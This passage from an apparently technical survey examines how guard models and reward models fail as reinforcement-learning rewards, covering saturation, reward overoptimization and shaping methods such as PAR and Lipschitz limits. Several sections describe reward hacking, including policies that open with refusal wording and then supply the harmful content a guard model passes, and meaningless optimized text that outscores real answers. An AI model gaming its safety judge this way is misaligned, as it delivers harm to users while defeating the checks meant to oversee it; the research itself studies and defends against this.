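| Classifier B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.052 | 4 |

Classifier A's score is about 40 times flatter, but a change half as large is enough to reverse its verdict. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 would make its confident scores even flatter without changing how far any text is from the threshold. A harmful reply can also lie in the middle of a wide, flat region of high safety scores, in which case the verdict is wrong and small changes to the reply won't reverse it.

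### Refusals that make harmful text look safe

With text, one phrase can change the logit a great deal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that refusal wording has this effect on many guard models, probably because of their training data. Developers often collect safe responses to harmful prompts from chatbots that refuse, and harmful responses from models without safety training. In the dataset used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard model can therefore lower its training loss by treating refusal wording as evidence of safety, even when harmful content accompanies it.

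Adding refusal wording to harmful responses, with the rest unchanged, switched WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the harmful responses in a test set. WildGuard had caught only 67% of them before the change, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Adding neutral sentences switched the verdict on less than 1%. Refusal wording switched it on 16% and 22% for two versions of GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before its verdict. For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, it did so on about 6%, and smaller versions were generally more vulnerable.

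More varied training data may help. Two guard models from NVIDIA were trained on a dataset with 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explained the danger or offered an alternative instead of simply refusing. Refusal wording reversed about 5% of their verdicts, little more than neutral sentences did. These models differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Feng and colleagues also tested a repair that switches off a small share of a guard model's internal components. Across seven models, it reduced the average share of reversed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and hardly affected normal accuracy.

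Lee and colleagues saw what may be the same weakness emerge during reinforcement learning. They trained two Llama models with WildGuard's probabilities as the reward, and used two other models as reference judges to find harmful responses that WildGuard confidently rated safe. Based on the judgments of one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, such responses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of the responses to harmful prompts in one run. The rise in the other run was smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

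The second reference judge, Qwen3Guard, showed no increase and labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. It may have been lenient because it is itself susceptible to refusal wording. No person checked these responses, so the finding rests on one judge and mainly on one run. Results on the standard benchmarks also conflicted, and a developer who looked only at HarmBench would have seen a clear success. The rate of successful attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs, while the StrongREJECT harm score rose in both.

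### The same problem in reward models

Reward models that judge general quality make similar mistakes. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) pairs good answers with flawed ones of similar length and structure. About two thirds of its 1,203 pairs concern law, policy or compliance. On the 967 pairs set aside for testing, eight reward models scored the good answer higher 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

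Accuracy on particular flaws can be much lower than the averages. One 3-billion-parameter model was right on every pair in one category of faulty reasoning, but on only 21% of pairs in which the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. In those pairs, it usually scored the overconfident answer higher. A medical answer that drops the warning about cold remedies would have this flaw. Editing the reward model's last layer reduced such errors, raising accuracy on the targeted categories by 21 percentage points on average.

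Optimization can also uncover errors unrelated to plausible writing. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) showed that a reward model at the top of a public ranking could give meaningless text found through optimization average scores of 34 to 44, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17. Random gibberish averaged −3, so a test with random text would have missed this failure.

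### Why a second judge may not notice

Using a different judge for evaluation helps only if it makes different errors. Lee and colleagues found that of the 30 harmful responses Jev had confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 with comparable confidence and WildGuard missed 16. If the models' errors were independent, about 3 would have overlapped.

More capable judges did not do much better than Jev on a small sample from the trained policies. Two people checked 200 responses, and the final labels marked as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the 10. However, the two people often disagreed, and no response that Jev had confidently passed got a harmful label from both. The 10 may therefore be borderline cases rather than obvious harm that every judge overlooked.

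Shared errors also limit what the Qwen experiment can show. The team did not evaluate the policy with the guard model used to train it, but an earlier version of Qwen3-235B helped label that guard model's training data. Qwen3-235B and the guard model may therefore share some mistakes. This casts little doubt on the safety of plain refusals, but it matters more for the hybrid model, which refused far less.

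### Does saturation cause these failures?

Saturation has little to do with the failure when the objective is incomplete. If a refusal and a helpful answer both score 0.9999, the safety score does not favour the helpful one. A finer score would usually not help, because the refusal is often safer. The refusal about paracetamol has the highest logit of the four replies, so training on the logits would favour refusal even more. The Qwen team's hybrid reward still used hard verdicts from a guard model, and refusals fell from 96.6% to 5.3% because the rest of the reward had changed.

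A classifier can also be wrong without being saturated. The reward models in the *HARVE* tests have a linear last layer and no sigmoid, so nothing compresses their scores near a maximum, yet they often ranked flawed answers first. The meaningless text that scored above 40 is a more extreme case. An optimizer can keep raising an unsaturated score, but when the score is wrong, raising it can make the text worse.

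There is some evidence, however, that removing gradations from a score can make hacking worse. Lee and colleagues trained Llama models with either Jev's probability or its 0-or-1 verdict (cut at 0.5) as the reward. The table compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training, using Qwen3Guard as the reference judge. Both columns show shares of responses to harmful prompts, and "missed harm" means harmful responses that Jev passed with at least 0.93 confidence.

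| Reward | All harm | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| 0 or 1, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| 0 or 1, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

When the reward was Jev's probability, the harm that Jev missed became rarer, though more slowly than the harm it detected. The same was true in most of the 11 runs that used this reward, across two policies and several training settings. When the reward was 0 or 1, missed harm increased significantly in both runs. Jev missed the same kinds of harm under both rewards, so the different results came from the form of the reward.

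One possible reason is that the 0-or-1 reward gives full marks to a reply with a 45% probability of harm, so training doesn't push the policy toward a clearly safe one. A reward based on the probability would give that reply only 0.55. This could explain why so much harm remained overall, but it explains less about replies that Jev passed with high confidence, since those earn nearly full marks either way. The 0-or-1 reward also gave all eight replies the same score in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% for the probability reward. Early in training, rewards within the remaining groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41 with the 0-or-1 reward and 0.06 with the probability reward. The experiment changed all of these things at once, so it can't show which mattered.

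The comparison is also only indirect evidence about saturated scores, because a 0-or-1 cut is different from saturation. The team ran it only on Llama, and the increase was statistically significant only for prompts about physical and mental health, where the second reference judge did not confirm it. The reference judges probably also overestimate the amount of missed harm. In two other runs that used Jev's probability, people reviewed responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, and judged only 13% of them harmful.

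## Can saturation protect against reward hacking?

Saturation can be useful when a classifier's highest scores are its least reliable. If the reward stops growing above a certain point, the policy gains nothing by searching further among outputs whose scores are probably wrong. In this case, the flat end of the sigmoid can act as a safeguard that an unbounded score would remove.

### How optimization goes too far

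Reward overoptimization means training against an imperfect reward until true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

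The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later losses. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it did not improve the gold score the policy could reach at a given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

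*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measured how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well in some settings. If the peak is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy, but their result suggests that collecting more data is a slow way to make further optimization safe.

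### Why errors at the top matter most

With a KL penalty of strength β (not the β in the curves above), the policy that maximizes the training objective gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Because the reward is in the exponent, the highest-scoring replies gain the most. Suppose the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the top tenth of its replies makes up 15% of the optimized policy's output. With β = 0.1, it makes up 63%.

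Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, used this formula to compare different kinds of error. A reward that put only the best replies in the wrong order looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to the starting model, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved away. They also measured how often rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria, agreed with a stronger judge about which of two replies was better. The rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Part of this gap may come from ties, which counted as errors and are likely when both replies meet most of the criteria.

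A ceiling on the reward limits the damage from reward hacking. If a reply that exploits an error and an ordinary good reply both reach the ceiling, they get the same factor e^(r/β), so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model.

### A sigmoid centred on a reference reply

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested this idea with a method called Preference as Reward, or PAR. For each prompt, the starting model writes one or more reference replies. The training reward is

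σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the sigmoid, r is the reward model's score for the policy's reply, and r_ref is its score for the reference. With several references, PAR averages the results. Most reward models learn from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the sigmoid of a score difference is the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. The PAR reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new reply beats the reference.

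The method follows two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centred scores start around 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. A reply that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 4 points above gets 0.98.

The team trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The win rate in the table is from AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length and measured against the starting model. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3 judged both.

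| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score standardized with a running mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
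| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum (Minmax) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Two other methods, which changed how the reward model was trained, also ended with a win rate of 0%. With the unshaped score, the policy learned to write long, meaningless text full of impressive words. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote a passage about "captivating cosmic threads".

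Clipping failed even though it limits the reward. A likely reason is that the limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling worked better. When Fu and colleagues capped the unshaped score at a constant, lower caps reduced reward hacking, as did a stronger KL penalty.

The difference between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates how much PAR can improve a model, because it compares the policies at a fixed point, after the unshaped run had collapsed. The team acknowledges that PAR had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. PAR's main advantage was that the win rate stayed high for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. When the team extended training to two passes, PAR's win rate held up while those of Minmax and WARM declined.

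In further PPO runs on a dataset of helpfulness conversations, the unshaped score caused Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B to collapse, and PAR prevented this. Qwen3-4B showed no clear collapse with either reward. To check the AI judges, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of replies from a PAR run. They gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

### Why the effect is weaker under GRPO

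PAR made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. The clearest benefit was with Llama 3.1 8B, where the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped score but ended near 62% with PAR. Even with PAR, the measured reward kept rising while the win rate fell, so PAR reduced the hacking but didn't stop it. With Qwen3-4B, the unshaped score had a slightly higher win rate, about 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

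Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, an additional network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and poor predictions distort the advantages. GRPO has no critic, so a bounded reward helps it less. In the PPO runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR. Fu and colleagues also proved that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, so the measurements support the explanation better than the theorem does.

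GRPO's normalization probably matters too, because it undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. Near the ceiling, a sigmoid can therefore slow PPO while GRPO still takes full-sized steps. A hard cap avoids this problem because replies at the cap have exactly equal rewards.

### Where the curve flattens

The team also tried a shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−3(x − 3))), where x is the centred score. It has the same ceiling as PAR but stays nearly flat at first and rises steeply around x = 3. The slopes below measure how much a small difference in score changes the training reward.

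| Centred score | Slope with PAR | Slope with the shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The shifted version had lower win rates early in training, and the policy hacked the reward later. At the start, the shifted curve's slope is several hundred times smaller than PAR's. At a centred score of 3, where PAR has largely levelled off, the shifted curve is at its steepest and gives the policy a strong incentive to keep raising its score. Besides having a ceiling, the curve therefore has to be steep where the policy starts and flat where the scores become unreliable.

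In these experiments, the reward model's preference scores tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, and the relationship weakened above that. PAR reduces the incentive to pursue these less reliable scores but doesn't remove it, because the sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is 0.16, still 64% of its maximum. The slope falls below a fifth of its maximum only at about 0.95.

Centring the score by subtracting a reference reply's score matters for the same reason. A sigmoid of the raw score performed substantially worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference reply. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so without a reference, the policy's initial scores may fall anywhere on the sigmoid.

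### The log-sigmoid transformation

The log-sigmoid reward in the comparison comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Their reward is

log σ(r − r_ref)

which is nearly a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. They derived it by defining a reply as "good" if it beats the reference, and asking for a policy that samples from the starting model's good replies. With the formula for the optimal policy, this requires a reward equal to the log-probability that the reply is good.

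Suppose one reply beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. People would probably see little difference between them. But with raw scores and a KL penalty of strength 1, training multiplies the ratio of the second reply's probability to the first's by about 10, because the second reply's odds of beating the reference are about 10 times as high. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

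The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one reply has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, while another has 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, so the second reply's extra safety makes up for its low helpfulness. Adding log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first reply and about 0.45 for the second. A very safe but unhelpful refusal would therefore lose some of the advantage it has when a developer adds raw scores.

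Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for the prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

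Replacing the reference with a constant 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw score. The team explains that the reward saturates before the policy has improved if the reference is too low, and stays almost linear if it is too high, which gives no protection against reward hacking.

The log-sigmoid reward did not prevent overoptimization in the PAR comparison, although its win rate of 47.6% was far better than that of the unshaped score. This is possibly because Fu and colleagues used the 85th percentile as the reference for the log-sigmoid reward, which makes it flatten later than PAR does. The log-sigmoid reward also has no lower limit, so very bad replies can still produce extreme values.

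### The case for rewards of 0 or 1

A 0-or-1 reward is an extreme case of saturation, since every reply that passes earns the same reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that this makes the reward harder to hack. They trained Qwen3-8B to make fewer factual errors, with a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the reply and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The alternative was VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that the pages support.

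| Reward | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore (continuous) | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| 0 or 1 | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The continuous and 0-or-1 rewards both reduced errors, but the continuous one made the answers much less useful. A policy can raise its share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or making trivially true general statements. With the 0-or-1 reward, adding true statements to an error-free reply doesn't increase the reward. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

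The checker mattered as much as the number of reward levels. VeriScore was still sensitive to writing style after it was made binary with a cutoff of 0.5. When the team asked their own checker for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the policy exploited the checker's stylistic biases. The yes-or-no version could also be hacked. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy kept errors low by writing short, uninformative answers, much as policies trained only on a guard model's verdict learned to refuse.

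Other studies report similar benefits. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation and found that discrete rewards delayed hacking and worked better than continuous ones from the same reward model. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends rewarding only the correct final answer to a physics problem, because a more detailed reward gave partial credit for formatting that didn't require solving the problem.

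One explanation, from *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026), is that continuous scores separate equally good replies, and the policy learns whatever causes the difference. For a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win a title, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

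Their remedy is to group similar scores. The method scores each reply several times while randomly switching off parts of the reward model, uses the variation to estimate which score differences are meaningful, and gives all replies in a group the same reward. They tested it with a reward model that had learned to reward mainly correctness, but also hedging words such as "possibly". When trained on the raw score, the policy hedged more and more and eventually completed fewer tasks correctly. Grouping the scores largely prevented this.

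In a test with four real reward models, grouping clearly improved the results in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the others. These runs used GRPO. Grouping may suit GRPO better than a sigmoid does, because equal rewards stay equal after normalization.

Simpler ways of discarding detail were less reliable. One reward model clearly separated a better answer from a worse one 99.2% of the time. Cutting the scores at the median reduced this to 67.6%, while grouping them reduced it only to 97.4%. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of the reward model's training data favoured hedging, but very badly when 20% did.

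### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling also makes good outputs harder to tell apart. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to draw boxes around objects in photographs, where the overlap with the correct box gives an exact measure of quality. Some runs used the overlap as the reward, and others used a 0 or 1 based on whether it exceeded 0.5 or 0.75. All did about equally well on the loosest test. On stricter tests, the models trained with 0-or-1 rewards did worse, and sampling more boxes per image did not help. The runs also used different training algorithms, but a 0-or-1 reward can't distinguish an acceptable box from a nearly perfect one.

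Making the highest scores reliable, where possible, may be better than ignoring them. In *Chasing the Tail*'s calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% of replies correctly still came close to the best possible win rate at a moderate distance from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a language model what distinguished one very good reply from another and added the answers to their rubrics. With several varied pairs per prompt, the trained policy's win rate on medical questions rose from 21.7% to 34.4%, and overoptimization began later. However, the rubrics' agreement with the judge on strong replies rose only from 40.3% to 47.9%, so the top scores were still far from reliable.

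### Early and late saturation

Saturation can stop training at a useful point or slow it from the start, depending on where the policy begins on the reward curve. Under PAR, a policy begins where the curve is steepest. Once it has gained 4 points of reward, further gains count about one-fourteenth as much, so saturation works as a stopping rule. A policy whose replies already have logits around 8 on a guard model is at the ceiling before training begins, and the low reward variance makes it learn slowly.

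If only the improved replies reach the ceiling, the policy shifts towards them, but the reward then doesn't favor any of them over the others. If nearly all the starting model's replies are already at the ceiling, the factor e^(r/β) in the formula for the optimal policy is practically the same for each of them, so the optimal policy is almost identical to the starting model.

This also helps explain why 0-or-1 rewards did well in the factuality experiments but poorly in the Jev experiments, where they increased the harm that the classifier missed. The fact-checking reward required a reply with no detected errors, which the starting model often failed to produce. Jev's threshold of 0.5 was low enough that a reply could pass without being clearly safe, so the policy stopped improving before it became safe.

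A developer could apply PAR's centring to a guard model. The four paracetamol replies have an average logit of 8.35. Using that as the reference gives rewards of 0.32 for the helpful reply, 0.51 for the evasive one, 0.76 for the bare refusal and 0.39 for the harmful one. The rewards are no longer saturated, but the refusal still ranks first and the harmful reply still scores higher than the helpful one, because any function that rises with the score preserves the order.

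The same limit applies whenever bad outputs already receive top scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. If a ceiling had given apologies and good answers the same score, the reward would have neither encouraged nor discouraged apologizing.

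## Does making the classifier smoother help?

A smoother classifier can give an optimizer a better gradient, and the best evidence for this comes from experiments with image generators. Much of the benefit in those experiments came from keeping the classifier's outputs away from the flat ends of the sigmoid, which developers can also do more directly. Text is harder because a small change in wording can reverse a sentence's meaning.

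### Gentle slopes and useful slopes

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit change in its input. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for any two inputs,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

For a differentiable function, this means the gradient is never longer than K. If K is 1 and two images are 0.1 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.1.

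A Lipschitz constant only sets an upper limit on how steep the score can be. A classifier that gives every image a score of 0.7 is perfectly smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 0, but it gives an optimizer no direction to follow. A saturated score is also nearly constant over large regions, even where the underlying logit is steep. To be useful, a score needs a slope that is neither extreme nor close to zero, and that points in the right direction.

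A Lipschitz limit also allows the gradient to change direction abruptly. Fine ripples in a classifier's score can stay within the limit and still reverse the gradient repeatedly over short distances. Ruling them out requires a stronger kind of smoothness, in which the gradient changes gradually. Sahu and colleagues recommend choosing classifiers for guidance by their smoothness as well as their accuracy.

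### Bounding the slope

GAN researchers adopted Lipschitz limits because ordinary discriminators saturate. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unbounded number f(x) instead of a probability. The critic maximizes

average f(real images) − average f(generated images)

while its Lipschitz constant stays at or below 1. Without that limit, the critic could increase the difference forever by multiplying all its outputs. With it, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

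In the simplest example in "Wasserstein GAN", the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line at a distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so moving the generated line closer always reduces it at the same rate. An ordinary GAN with a perfect discriminator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is log 2 at every distance except zero, so it provides no gradient for moving the line closer. Training a Wasserstein critic for longer makes its gradient more reliable, without the vanishing gradient that longer training causes in an ordinary discriminator.

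Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned overly simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, the gradient also shrank or grew exponentially from layer to layer, depending on the clipping threshold. Their alternative adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss:

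10 · (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

The penalty applies at random points on straight lines between real and generated images. It is zero when the gradient has length 1 and 10 when the length is 0 or 2, so it discourages flatness as well as steepness. Gulrajani and colleagues chose this form because the best possible critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data. A one-sided penalty would act only on lengths above 1, so it would not penalize a completely flat critic.

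"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" tested the gradient penalty on 200 randomly chosen network designs. A design counted as successful if its images passed a threshold on the Inception score, which is higher for clear and varied images. At a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the gradient penalty, 42 succeeded with both methods, and none succeeded only as a standard GAN. On the same design, the two methods produced images of similar quality, so the main gain was reliability.

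*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) limits the slope by rescaling the weights instead. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, so dividing the matrix by this value limits the stretch to a factor of 1. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is also at most 1, provided the activation functions don't stretch distances. Without this normalization, the constant of a network with four layers that each stretch by up to 50 could be as high as 50⁴, or 6.25 million.

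Neither technique made GANs fully reliable. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom, 2019) surveyed the proposed remedies and concluded that none had completely solved the instability.

### Why the limit works

*How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (Qin, Mitra and Wonka, 2018) argues that the improvement comes mainly from restricting the range of the network's logits, rather than from the gentle slope itself. Two images can be only so far apart, so limiting the network's slope also limits the range of its logits. The logits then stay near zero, where the usual loss functions are almost linear.

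They trained a GAN with the non-saturating loss on photographs of faces and varied the spectral limit on each layer. The third column below gives the size of the slope of one half of the discriminator's loss with respect to the logit. A lower FID is better.

| Limit per layer | Range of logits | Slope of the loss | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8.1 to 126.5 | 0.000 to 1.000 | 18.95 |
| 1 | −0.7 to 2.1 | 0.110 to 0.664 | 6.11 |
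| 0.5 | −0.18 to 0.13 | 0.468 to 0.545 | 8.04 |
| 0.25 | −0.006 to 0.006 | 0.498 to 0.502 | 12.71 |

With a limit of 5, some logits were so large that the loss was completely flat, while a limit of 1 kept the slope from falling below 0.11. Tighter limits made the slope more uniform but the images worse. Qin and colleagues attribute the worse images to a numerical side effect, in which the gradients became so small that a constant meant to prevent division by zero in the optimizer slowed training.

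To separate the two effects, they replaced the loss L(z) with L(αz)/α. A tiny α keeps the scaled logits in the range where the loss is nearly linear, and dividing by α restores the size of the gradient. In a network with a limit of 50 per layer, which is practically no limit, setting α to 10⁻⁹ improved the FID from 184 to 7.05, close to the best result in the table. They then did the reverse on images of handwritten digits, keeping the limit at 1 but multiplying the logits by 1,000, and the FID worsened from 3.9 to 149.

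So a steep network trained well with a loss that didn't saturate, while a smooth network failed with one that did. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) fits this explanation. It shows that the original GAN loss can give uninformative gradients on its own but behaves well with a Lipschitz penalty. This suggests that for a safety classifier with logits around 8, changing how the optimizer uses the logits might give much of the benefit of smoothing without retraining.

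### Smoother activation functions

In 2023, Ma and colleagues smoothed an existing image classifier, a ResNet, without retraining it. The network used the ReLU activation function, which returns 0 for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1. They replaced it with Softplus:

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

The slope of Softplus is the sigmoid of βx, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. A smaller β makes the rise more gradual, and a very large β gives a curve almost identical to ReLU. Replacing ReLU with Softplus makes the gradient change less abruptly, which is the stronger kind of smoothness. It doesn't lower the limit on each layer's slope, because neither function has a slope above 1.

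They used each version to guide a diffusion model and generated 10,000 images. The calibration error is the ECE, averaged over the denoising steps.

| Activation function | Calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34% | 7.17 |
| Softplus, β = 8 | 31% | 6.99 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 26% | 6.89 |
| Softplus, β = 4 | 21% | 6.73 |
| Softplus, β = 3 | 7% | 6.61 |

Ma and colleagues expected an improvement because of a theorem about estimated probabilities. The theorem assumes that the true function stays above some positive constant, and that both the function and its estimate are smooth with bounded higher derivatives. Under these assumptions, if the error in the estimate shrinks to zero, so does the error in the gradient of its logarithm.

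A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the error in the probability is never larger than δ, and the slope of the error changes by at most B per unit of distance. If the slope is s at some point, it takes a distance of at least s/B on either side to fall to zero, and the error changes by at least s²/B in total over that stretch. The error can change by at most 2δ, so s can't exceed √(2δB). With δ at 0.01 and B at 1, the slope is wrong by at most about 0.14. With B at 10,000, the limit is about 14, which rules out very little.

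The experiment fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. ECE differs from the error in the theorem, since a classifier can have a low ECE while its probabilities for individual images are far off. Softplus changes the classifier's scores as well as its gradients. At an input of 0, it returns 0.23 when β is 3, whereas ReLU returns 0, and these shifts add up over many layers. If the shifts made the classifier less confident, its scores would also be less saturated, and that alone could have strengthened the guidance. The FID also improved by only 8%, and the diffusion model was from 2021.

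### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the training targets of 1 for safe examples and 0 for harmful ones with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. The loss for a safe example is then lowest at a logit of 2.9, so training no longer favours ever larger logits. The sigmoid's slope at 2.9 is about 0.05, roughly 140 times its slope at a logit of 8.

The benefit for reinforcement learning is less clear. Label smoothing gives every safe example the same target, so the loss penalizes any difference between two safe replies. A classifier that fitted these targets perfectly would give the helpful reply about paracetamol, the evasive one and the bare refusal 0.95 each, so their reward variance would be zero. By contrast, a target of 0.9 that records a real disagreement among ten annotators carries information about that particular text.

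Label smoothing also constrains the scores only at the training examples. Between them, the scores can still change abruptly, and an optimizer can still find outputs with logits far above 2.9.

### Gradients that follow visible features

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Following such gradients often produces adversarial noise, faint patterns that raise the classifier's score without making the image look more like the target.

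In adversarial training, the developer searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Faint patterns gradually lose their influence on the score, so raising the score requires larger, more visible changes. In the 2022 paper, following the gradient of a classifier trained this way produced less noise and brought images closer to the target class than following an ordinary classifier's gradient.

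A method that takes less computation is to average the classifier's loss over randomly altered copies of the image. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) used ten alterations, including shifts, changes in size and colour, and blanked-out patches. With a standard ResNet-50, the accumulated gradient began to show the colour and shape of the target object. The paper also proves that averaging a bounded loss over random noise makes it Lipschitz. In one dimension, if the loss lies between −C and C and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the averaged loss has a slope of at most about 0.8C/σ.

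But averaging can't restore a slope that is missing over a wide area. Suppose a classifier scores everything to the right of a threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. Averaging with Gaussian noise turns the step into a ramp, but four standard deviations from the threshold, the ramp's slope is only 0.03% of its maximum. An output far inside the safe region would still provide almost no gradient.

### Discriminators as rewards

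In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a policy's, and its score becomes the policy's reward. This is closer to reinforcement learning with a guard model than image guidance is, because the policy learns from the score's value, not its gradient. A smoother discriminator can still help by giving partial reward to behaviour close to the expert's.

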